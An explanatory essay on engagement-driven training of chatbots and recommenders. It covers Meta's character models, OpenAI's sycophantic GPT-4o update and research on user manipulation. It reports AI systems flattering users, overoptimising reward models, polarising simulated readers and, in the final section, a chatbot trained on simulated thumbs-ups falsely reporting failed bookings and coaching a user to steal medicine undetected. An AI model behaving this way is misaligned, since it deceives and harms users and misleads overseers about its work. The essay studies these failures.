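Meta runs a service on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger where people create AI characters and chat with them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved the underlying model over 15 versions, with engagement as the stated goal. Seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024, and eight came between then and April 2025.

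Here the main reward came from annotators, who read conversations or chatted with the characters, then ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the character model to produce replies that the reward model scored highly. Users' logged conversations still supplied many of the prompts for each round of training, and live tests on users measured whether a new version had worked.

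The researchers had tried giving user signals a larger part. They trained models to predict whether a person would carry on within ten minutes, add a heart, press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write a comment. They concluded that such models were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for reasons that are quite specific:

- People often skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the model favours long answers over asking what the user meant.
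- People tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Nie and colleagues link this to the flattery that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between, say, romantic role-play and image requests, so a model can predict reactions by recognising the topic without judging the reply.
- A user who was already happy earlier in the conversation is more likely to react well whatever comes next.

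In the end they used two of the signals, continuing and thumbs-up, to help choose training examples. The system generated several replies to a real user's message, ranked them using scores based on these signals, and kept the best one if its score was high enough. This still rewards what users react to, but less strongly than letting the model search freely for whatever raises the score.

### Breadth and depth

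Meta tested each release for seven days, typically giving 10% of traffic the new version and 10% the old one. It measured two things. Engagement breadth is the average share of periods in the week, such as days, in which a person used the product. Engagement depth is the average amount of use among people who used it at all:

depth = total use ÷ number of people with any use.

The paper doesn't say whether "use" means messages, minutes or something else.

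Depth can be misleading by itself because a new version can change which users are counted in the average. Suppose 400 people in the control group chat during the week and send an average of 50 messages each, so depth is 50. The new version puts off 100 light users who would have sent 10 messages each. The remaining 300 people still send the other 19,000 messages, so depth rises to about 63, an increase of 27%, although nobody is chatting more. Breadth would fall in this case, so it is useful to report both.

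Seven of the eight releases after launch did better than the version they replaced. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. The largest gain in depth for any release was 19.4%. These gains are far larger than the fractions of a percent reported for mature feeds and notification systems.

The gain may be partly due to the product being new and having more room to improve. Added features also contributed. Version 9 could draw pictures when asked, which raised breadth by 1.7%. Version 10 could send pictures without being asked, which Nie and colleagues consider the main reason for a further 2.1% increase. A seven-day test can't distinguish a lasting improvement from temporary interest in a new feature. The researchers also say that the models weren't responsible for all of the growth in total engagement over the nine months.

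The model improved in some ways and worsened in others as it was optimised for engagement. In conversations where testers mildly challenged the characters, the share of replies that broke the character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Needless refusals on user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5%. These changes seem good for users, who had written the characters and wanted them to stay in character. However, version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of competition mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the general model that Meta had started from, though this may not matter much to people who use the model to chat with characters.

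Using recent conversations mattered a lot. When the researchers trained the same model on prompts from the latest version's conversations instead of older prompts, depth was 10.6% higher. A company that wants to improve this kind of chatbot quickly therefore has a reason to train each version on people's conversations with the one just before it.

### The failure of version 12

Before a release, Meta compared the new model's replies with the old model's on the same prompts. The win rate, as measured by a reward model, is the share of prompts on which the new reply scores higher. A win rate of 50% means no improvement, and the win rates of successful versions were usually between 50% and 65%.

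Version 12 reached a win rate of 70.7% on prompts from user traffic, which looked like the best result so far. In the live test, however, breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. The win rate on prompts from internal testers, only 43.7%, had been a warning. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model overrated.

A reward model is most reliable on replies similar to those in its training data. Reinforcement learning searches for replies with unusually high scores. Some of these replies are better, but the reward model overrates others, and the harder the search, the larger the share of overrated replies is likely to be. The service's reward models made many mistakes that this search could find. One trained on annotations up to November 2024 agreed with annotators on only 62% of the next batch of logged conversations and 55%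 of the next batch of live chats, compared with 50% expected by chance. After training on that batch, the figures rose to 74% and 67%.

Emoji use also rose sharply around versions 11 and 12, and correcting the reward model wasn't enough to control it. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so that emojis couldn't earn reward directly. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the conversation histories in the prompts. A language model imitates the style of earlier turns, so habits from one version can persist in the next through the logged conversations.

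After version 12, Meta set a ceiling of 65% on the reward model's win rate and aimed for 60%. Versions 13 to 15 stayed under the ceiling and raised engagement again. The rule is easy to apply because staff can check the win rate before any user sees the new model. But it is based on a single failure, and the team also changed its annotation guidelines and data after version 12, so nobody knows how much the ceiling contributed to the recovery. The ceiling also protects engagement but doesn't necessarily protect users, since a version that raised engagement by flattering people could have a win rate of 60%.

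Reward-model scores can diverge from real behaviour in recommender systems as well as in chatbots. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports that a recommender with improvements on some reward-model scores produced no significant change in the main measures of engagement when tested. A later version, whose training limited updates to cases where the reward model seemed reliable, raised engagement significantly.

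### Predicting the test before running it

Live tests limit the speed of all these loops, because they are slow and the operator has a limited number of users to divide between versions. Chai's founder told Latent Space that the company had cut its 30-day feedback loop to about three hours, which must mean it was using a substitute measure for retention.

Han and colleagues found a way for Meta to estimate whether a new model would get more hearts before users tried it. They ran ten earlier versions of Meta AI on the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the heart model's scores for each version's replies. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts when users tried each version. The researchers warned that slow outcomes such as retention are much harder to predict.

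In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) tried to predict engagement with an assistant deployed by Meta. They trained a classifier on logged conversations to estimate whether a person would return for a new session within six hours. Each candidate assistant then answered 4,832 fixed prompts, and the classifier scored the answers. A formula fitted to past experiments predicted whether the candidate would raise or lower engagement over seven days. It used the difference in scores between the candidate and the control, along with a few other facts known in advance. If the evidence was too uncertain, the system made no prediction.

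The study covers 489 comparisons between a candidate and a control, from 27 experiments. The strictest test used 113 comparisons from eight experiments that took place after the researchers had fixed the formula. In 68 of these, engagement really did change by a statistically significant amount. The system made 75 predictions of a change and got 58 right, which gives a precision of 58/75 = 77.3% and a recall of 58/68 = 85.3%. The F1 score, which combines the two, is

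2 × 58/(75 + 68) = 81.1%.

None of the 17 errors was in the wrong direction; in those cases the live test found no significant change. The classifier's score without the formula did far worse, with an F1 of 34.3% and 31 predictions in the wrong direction.

Most of that improvement comes from including information about whether the candidate belongs to a more or less capable tier of models than the control. When the tiers differed, the classifier alone was almost always wrong about the direction, and adding this information corrected it. When both assistants came from the same tier, the full system had an F1 of 66.7% and the classifier alone 63.0%, a difference too small to rule out chance. Meta uses the system to choose between training checkpoints of a model and between system prompts, and those comparisons are mostly within a tier. For such comparisons, the system is moderately reliable,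 but less so than the 81.1% figure suggests.

A predictor of this kind can let staff discard some bad versions before any user chats with them. It can also greatly increase the number of versions that a company considers. If staff test only the highest-scoring of several hundred candidates, they will tend to pick versions that the predictor overrates, much as reinforcement learning in version 12 favoured responses that the reward model overrated. Li and colleagues recommend using the predictions only to decide what to test, and still basing releases on live experiments and human review.

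They also acknowledge that engagement differs from user welfare, since the classifier's label is the same whether someone returns because the assistant helped or because it didn't. A version that would help a small group of users but barely change the average might never be tested.

### Letting software propose the experiments

In most of this work, people still decide what to try, but at the video app Kuaishou, a language-model agent has taken over part of that job for a system that recommends shopping videos. In *A/B Agent*, Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026) built the agent from a general-purpose language model and a library of strategies from past experiments. When asked to raise sales, the agent looks up what worked in similar situations and writes a new strategy with specific settings. After a live test, it uses the results to adjust the settings or try another approach, and adds its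 findings to the library.

The agent scores each test by adding up the gains in the main metrics and subtracting a penalty for any fall in the guardrail metrics. Before a strategy goes live, automated checks and human experts look for risks to the system. The experts can block a strategy, but they don't edit it or judge whether it is likely to be beneficial.

In live tests on 10% of traffic, the agent tried five strategies in eight days, and the fifth raised the value of goods sold by 4.8%. Human experts on the same problem took ten rounds and 14 days to reach a 2.7% increase. The confidence intervals are wide (2.4% to 7.3% for the agent, −0.2% to 5.6% for the experts) and overlap considerably, and each result was measured against a separate control group. The agent was clearly faster, but it is less certain that its strategy was better, especially since 4.8% is the best of five results,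 each from a test of only one or two days.

The agent's final strategy raised the number of orders by only about 1%, which could be chance, so most of the extra sales value seems to have come from larger or more expensive purchases. All four guardrail metrics (watch time, live-stream sales, and total sales and total orders on the platform) rose slightly, but none significantly. None of these would have fallen during a two-day test if shoppers had bought things they soon regretted.

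## Why did OpenAI release a flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025?

OpenAI released the update because people in its A/B tests liked it, and the company trusted that result over the doubts of staff who had chatted with the new version and thought it felt off. The update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, reached all users on Friday 25 April 2025, and by Monday OpenAI was withdrawing it.

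OpenAI published its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). Some spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The two accounts agree on the main sequence of events, but the claim that the flattering version brought people back more often comes only from unnamed employees.

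### How OpenAI chose the update

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, each trained slightly differently. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then tried these on some of ChatGPT's users. Staff called the winning version HH. According to four employees, users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI has confirmed that the users who tried the model seemed to like it, and that it considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns" in its A/B tests. OpenAI hasn't published the results.

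Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that in early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how often people used the chatbot, and that this was controversial among colleagues who cared more about impressive research. By April 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure of success for the company.

HH also had to pass a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that HH had felt off to the team, too eager to keep conversations going and over the top in its praise. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI's account is vaguer. It says that some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, that some were more concerned about tone and style, and that it hadn't explicitly told testers to look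 for sycophancy. If the employees are right, the team had identified the problem before the launch, which makes the decision to release HH harder to excuse.

OpenAI confirms that it had to choose between good test results and its testers' subjective doubts, and says that launching was "the wrong call". The decision to launch was less foolish than it now looks, because employees often guess wrong about what users will like. But the Model Behavior team was judging whether the replies were good, not predicting whether users would like them, and the experiment didn't measure how good the replies were.

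### Four days in April

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users complained almost at once. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential". OpenAI later said that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

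Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring an older version of ChatGPT, which took about 24 hours.

Test users had preferred the model, but people hated it after its release. The complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, who may differ from the average person in an experiment. Flattery that is pleasant in one reply can also become tiresome after fifty. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

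### What went wrong in training

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

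A made-up example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Someone asks ChatGPT about a bad business plan. The main reward gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while a reward based on thumbs gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has a share *w* of the total weight, the flattering reply wins when

0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* > 1.0(1 − *w*) + 0.3*w*,

which is when *w* is above 0.4. With a share of 0.25, the honest reply still wins by 0.825 to 0.675. Now suppose another change pushes towards flattery as strongly as a further 0.25 would. It would look harmless by itself too, but with both changes the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.65.

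Testing the finished model should have caught this, but OpenAI's A/B test counted thumbs ratings, the same reaction that training had just started to reward. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-ups with flattery would tend to do well. A separate measure of sycophancy might have exposed the problem, but OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one, even though sycophancy was against its Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

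According to the same reporting, OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The company's published explanation in May was less definite, and it hasn't released an experiment that removes one change at a time. The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker claimed to have extracted the prompt, which supposedly told ChatGPT to "match the user's vibe". The Sunday-night fix doesn't show whether the old prompt was responsible, since a new prompt can suppress a habit that came from training.

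### The replacement was sycophantic too

OpenAI said it had gone back to a version with "more balanced" behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify this as GG, released in late March, and report that it was also one of the sycophantic versions. They write that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Altman had said publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which fits their description of GG. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* instead says the replacement was a version from November 2024. OpenAI's description, "the previous GPT‑4o version", fits the March version better.

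If GG was the replacement, the rollback removed the worst flattery but left many people with a milder form of it until GPT-5 became the default in August. In that case, the thumbs signal added in April can't fully explain the flattery. Altman and other leaders were already getting strange emails in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, suggests an earlier cause. It reports that an internal shift towards user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. The longer text of the article, reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), describes the method. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed a user two replies and asked which was better. OpenAI turned these choices into a training signal,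 an approach that staff called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

People who worked on the model said that early versions trained heavily on such signals were hardly better at science or reasoning in OpenAI's internal tests. These versions did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers. One employee described the resulting rise in daily users as a "'wow' bump", without giving a figure. Engineers kept relying on the signals for later updates, although some colleagues warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

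The number of comparisons makes the results precise but doesn't make them a better measure of what is good for people. With a million independent choices, the standard error of a reply style's win rate is at most √(0.25/1,000,000), or 0.05 percentage points. If people choose flattering replies 55% of the time when an honest one would serve them better, a million choices will measure that 55% precisely, and training on them will push the model towards flattery. People also choose before acting on the advice, so they can't yet know whether it was good.

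All of this comes from the Journal's unnamed sources. OpenAI has confirmed that it used side-by-side preferences to test new models and trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It hasn't publicly confirmed the name LUPO, the internal warnings or the size of the effect on daily users.

### What OpenAI says it wants, and the 5% goal

After the rollback, OpenAI changed its launch rules to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a release, based on testers' judgements or imperfect measurements, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to test for sycophancy before deployment and, in some cases, to let volunteers try new versions early. If OpenAI had followed this rule in April, it would probably have held HH back. But the company still decides how serious a tester's objection must be to block a release.

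OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". In its policy statement *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It said that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. It introduced reminders to take a break in long sessions. It also said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful.

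That inference is weak here, although it is reasonable for most products most of the time. If the four employees are right, HH made people more likely to return each day as well as flattering them, so return visits would have counted in favour of the version that OpenAI had to withdraw. OpenAI mentioned this in neither of its two explanations of the April failure.

The pressure to raise usage grew that autumn. In the spring, OpenAI had declared a "code orange", an internal alert that directs staff to an urgent problem, over sycophancy. In October, Turley declared another over competition. According to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack, he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

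Such a goal gives staff a reason to favour whichever version brings people back, at a time when the company's leaders think a less flattering model has cost it users. A faster app, better search or advertising could also bring in more users without flattery, and Fidji Simo, who led OpenAI's products, was asking for more speed and reliability. OpenAI has said that its daily and weekly user numbers keep reaching all-time highs, but this doesn't show whether it met the target or why people came.

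In early December 2025, Altman declared a "code red", telling staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT. In his memo, as quoted by Schechner and colleagues, he called for "better use of user signals". In the longer text that Low reposted, he gave reaching the top of LM Arena as an example. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, told a conference that the code red was "a way of forcing company focus", Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI told the Journal that it balances user feedback against expert review and safety checks, and that it had changed its training so that feedback signals couldn't become too powerful.

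The memo therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI chose flattery again. User signals can reveal wrong answers, slow replies and needless refusals, and a company that ignored them would build a worse chatbot. Whether using them leads to flattery depends on how much weight OpenAI gives them and what can overrule them, and OpenAI hasn't published either.

### GPT-5 and the campaign for GPT-4o

OpenAI had already made its models less sycophantic by then. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI reported a score of 0.052 on a fixed set of messages likely to invite sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI had also changed its method, and now looked for sycophancy in live A/B tests, which had not detected it in April.

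Many users found GPT-5 cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. By October he was saying that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company began letting people choose a personality such as "friendly" or "candid".

In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said complaints about the earlier withdrawal had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If ChatGPT had several hundred million, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, the number would be several times higher. The percentage is also a poor measure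 of GPT-4o's popularity among those who could choose it, since free users couldn't.

People protested again. Thousands of messages about GPT-4o filled the chat during a podcast with Altman, and some users tried to build their own copies through OpenAI's paid programming interface. This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. Business and education customers could keep using the model in custom chatbots until 3 April, when OpenAI removed it from every ChatGPT plan.

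These protests raise a problem for OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction. The people who campaigned for GPT-4o had used it for months and thought about what they wanted, so their preference was more considered than a careless click. A measure of long-term satisfaction might well have favoured keeping the model for them, whether or not it was good for them.

### What recent system cards report

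A system card is a document in which a developer reports how it tested a model. The card for the August 2026 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), has no section on sycophancy in its contents list. It does have tests for related problems, in which a simulated user holds a long, deliberately difficult conversation with the model. The scores are the share of the model's messages that complied with OpenAI's policies:

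| Test | Previous model (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |

The fall was statistically significant only for self-harm, where the share of messages breaking the rules tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI released the model anyway, because it had seen no increase in undesirable replies in experiments on real users. It said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

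This looks a little like April 2025, when good results from live users also outweighed a warning from elsewhere. The important difference is that OpenAI says this time it checked the live conversations for bad replies, instead of relying on whether people liked them. The simulated conversations are also much harder than ordinary use. But rare failures are hard to detect in a small live experiment, and the card doesn't give the experiment's size or margin of error.

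Scores on all three tests improved with the next major model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), but none of the tests directly measures sycophancy. A chatbot could pass the emotional-reliance test, for example, while praising a hopeless business plan. OpenAI still seems to regard flattery as an unresolved problem. In October 2026, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reported that the company was putting more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when they are wrong.

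## Do systems trained on user feedback learn to manipulate people?

In simulations, systems trained on user feedback do learn to manipulate users, sometimes within a few rounds of training. It is harder to judge whether this happens in real products, because the simulations included users designed to reward manipulation, and actual users may respond differently.

### When changing the user pays

Suppose a news app earns a reward for how much people engage with each article it shows. Neutral articles earn 0.6 each. A provocative article earns only 0.4, because the reader dislikes it. But it also leaves the reader angrier about politics, and because of that anger, every later article earns 0.9.

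With a discount factor of *γ*, an endless run of neutral articles is worth

0.6 + 0.6*γ* + 0.6*γ*² + … = 0.6/(1 − *γ*).

One provocative article, followed by the angry reader's engagement, is worth

0.4 + 0.9*γ*/(1 − *γ*).

The second total is larger when 0.4(1 − *γ*) + 0.9*γ* > 0.6, which simplifies to *γ* > 0.4. At *γ* = 0.9, the total is 8.5 with the provocative start and 6.0 with the neutral articles. A discount factor of 0.4 would be very low for a system meant to bring people back, since an article two steps ahead would count 16% as much as the current one.

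Training favours whichever sequence of articles earned more reward, so a system can learn to make readers angrier without anyone at the company intending it. The policy may contain nothing that corresponds to anger or politics. The reward also doesn't distinguish between finding out what a reader likes and changing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that a recommender could completely overwrite someone's preferences and still count as performing well, as long as the person stayed engaged.

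The same numbers could describe a good change if the first article were a dull chess lesson that led the reader to enjoy the game much more. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes this point with a formal model in which a person's way of evaluating things can change. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but once the system has shown him some, he wants more. What he wants from the system after the change conflicts with what he wanted before. A different story with exactly the same mathematics can make the influence seem welcome. The calculation therefore predicts when a system will change people, but deciding which changes are manipulation requires a separate ethical argument.

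### Finding the incentive in a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) presents a way to check for this kind of incentive without knowing how strongly the variables affect each other. An analyst draws a diagram with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. For a recommender rewarded for clicks, one arrow runs from the posts it shows to the user's opinions, and another from those opinions to clicks.

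The system has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if it can get more reward by influencing that variable. More exactly, the analyst imagines that the system's decision can affect the reward only through that variable, and asks whether the expected reward would still change. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. The user's later opinions lie on such a path. Knowing the user's earlier opinions would help the system choose a post, but they aren't on such a path because its choice can't change them.

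The proof is most useful for ruling out an incentive. If no path exists, the system can't gain by influencing the variable. If one exists, the incentive may still be tiny, and Everitt and colleagues say their method can't compare the strength of incentives. Nearly any recommender, including one for gardening videos, has a path through its users' opinions. The proof also depends on the diagram correctly showing which variables affect which.

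One way to remove the system's incentive to change a user's opinions is to reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions.

### A simulated feed that polarised its readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, used these diagrams to analyse recommenders built with reinforcement learning. They define user tampering as influencing a user's preferences or opinions to earn more reward later. Because this changes the user rather than the formula that turns clicks into reward, several proposed ways to stop a system from interfering with its own reward don't apply to user tampering.

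They also distinguish two claims that are easily confused. Tampering is "learnable" if the system can gain by changing the user. A system "exploits" it if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations couldn't change anyone's preferences. The second definition doesn't refer to intentions, but it is hard to apply to a real product because nobody can train it in that world.

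In a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a recommender showed each simulated user 30 political articles, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. The "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Whenever users saw an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on research which found that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

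The recommender used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. It first showed left-wing users mostly left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed their leanings. In roughly the second quarter of the session, it showed them mostly right-wing articles, although they seldom clicked on them. It then returned to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. Right-wing users got the reverse. Centrists, whom the simulation didn't allow it to polarise, got what they already liked. The pattern also appeared with users whose click rates the recommender had not encountered in training.

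This can increase total clicks. If the strong-left user's preferences never changed, 30 left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. Suppose instead that *k* right-wing articles are enough to raise the user's click rate to the 75% limit. The session then gets an average of 0.1*k* + 0.75(30 − *k*) clicks, which is more than 12 as long as *k* is 16 or less. The recommender could therefore spend more than half the session on articles the user dislikes and still get more clicks than if it had shown only left-wing articles to a user whose preferences stayed the same.

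Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simpler rule, which picked articles at random for the first ten steps and then stuck with whichever source had got the most clicks per article. It got about as many clicks as the trained recommender. They find this worrying, because training kept producing the tampering policy even though an alternative worked about as well. The result is also somewhat reassuring, since an operator might be able to avoid tampering without losing much engagement. But the random articles would have polarised some users by accident, so the comparison doesn't show how many clicks a recommender could get without polarising anyone.

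### Does a short horizon remove the problem?

If the news app counted only the current article, it would choose the neutral one, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. A short time horizon, where only the near consequences of an action count towards the reward, can therefore seem like a safeguard. Chai's reward models and Meta's training on hearts both scored one reply at a time.

Carroll and colleagues find that shortening the horizon helps in some cases and makes others worse. It helps when the influence takes many steps, since a system with a shorter horizon can't learn it. It also helps when influence lowers reward at first. Bob rates his first conspiracy theory at −100 and each later one at +100, so converting him increases total reward only if the system counts at least three steps. They also prove a result for simple cases in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't change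 back. If the changed person yields a higher average reward per step, changing them is the best policy once the horizon is long enough, because the accumulated gain eventually exceeds the initial loss.

A longer horizon may also reduce manipulation, as with clickbait. A misleading headline earns a click today but reduces trust in the site later, so a system with a horizon of one step will choose it and one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove the incentive to influence people.

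A system trained with a short horizon may also act on longer-term incentives in practice. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that improve their results by changing the data they will later receive. A recommender can predict clicks better by learning about its users, by making their interests more predictable, or by driving away users who are hard to predict. The paper calls an incentive "hidden" if the training method keeps the system from acting on it, as a one-step horizon is supposed to do.

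Krueger and colleagues used a small game to test whether agents trained only on immediate reward would learn to give some of it up for more reward later. In each round, an agent can cooperate or defect. Defecting earns it half a point more in that round but lowers its reward in the next round by a full point. An agent trained only on the current round's reward should therefore defect, and agents trained in the ordinary way did. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this loop, many of the agents learned to cooperate, although each one's own training still used only the current round's reward. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it stands for anything that lowers reward now and earns more later, such as making a reader angry.

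Large populations and frequent selection both made this more likely. It happened even when the outer loop selected after every round, probably because an agent that cooperates in one round usually cooperated in the round before and is now receiving the benefit. A similar correlation can mislead a single learner. Q-learning with a one-step horizon and no outer loop kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

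In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, an outer loop that selected for accurate predictions made accuracy rise faster, and users' interests drifted faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and usually only one type was left after a few hundred steps. The researchers had built both kinds of drift into the simulation, so the finding is only that selection amplified them, and it did so only for recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) describes a related problem in A/B tests. When some types of user leave faster than others, a version can retain more people during the test and still do badly in the long run.

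An A/B test is also an outer loop. Suppose the news app's engineers train two versions, both with a horizon of one article, and one happens to open with something provocative. In a week-long test with one article a day, that version earns less than the neutral one on the first day but more over the week (0.4 + 6 × 0.9 = 5.8 per reader, against 4.2), so the engineers release it to everyone. Although training counted only the current article, the test also counted the effect on later days. Meta's seven-day tests of its character models could in principle select for changes in users in the same way.

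Such tests probably select much less strongly than the simulations did, because each test compares only a few versions, and one of them has to happen to change users in a profitable way. This is more likely on a large platform, which runs many tests.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another agent benefited from its investment. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. The equivalent in an A/B test would be to move people between versions every day. Companies instead keep each person on one version, because otherwise they couldn't tell which version had brought someone back.

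### Training a chatbot on simulated thumbs-ups

The most direct experiment on chatbots needed neither a long horizon nor an outer loop. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, to please simulated users.

In each round, the model talked with a batch of users played by a second language model, which also rated each conversation from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model on these examples with KTO, an algorithm that needs only separate good and bad examples. This suits thumbs ratings, because users give them without comparing two replies. The researchers repeated the process with the updated model until the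 ratings stopped rising, then evaluated the version with the highest ratings, as a company might.

Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations, so the chatbot couldn't succeed by memorising a few conversations. They fell into four settings:

| Setting | What the user brings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A harmful habit, such as gambling, and a wish for approval | Encourage the habit and leave out the dangers |
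| Booking | A request for a ticket, which fails because of an error that the user can't see | Report a successful booking, ignore the error or talk the user out of going |
| Advice | Doubts about whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

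At first, every simulated user gave gameable feedback, which a system can improve by misleading, flattering or harming the person who gives it. Even then, the chatbot wasn't certain to become harmful. Before training, it behaved well in most conversations, though it gave some bad advice and was rather sycophantic about politics. The training could build only on chance differences between its replies. If one reply was slightly more indulgent and got a better rating, similar replies became more common in the next round, and some of those were more indulgent still. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her how to avoid being noticed.

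Some of this behaviour carried over to situations the models had not been trained on. A model trained only in the advice setting also told users that failed bookings had gone through. Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model.

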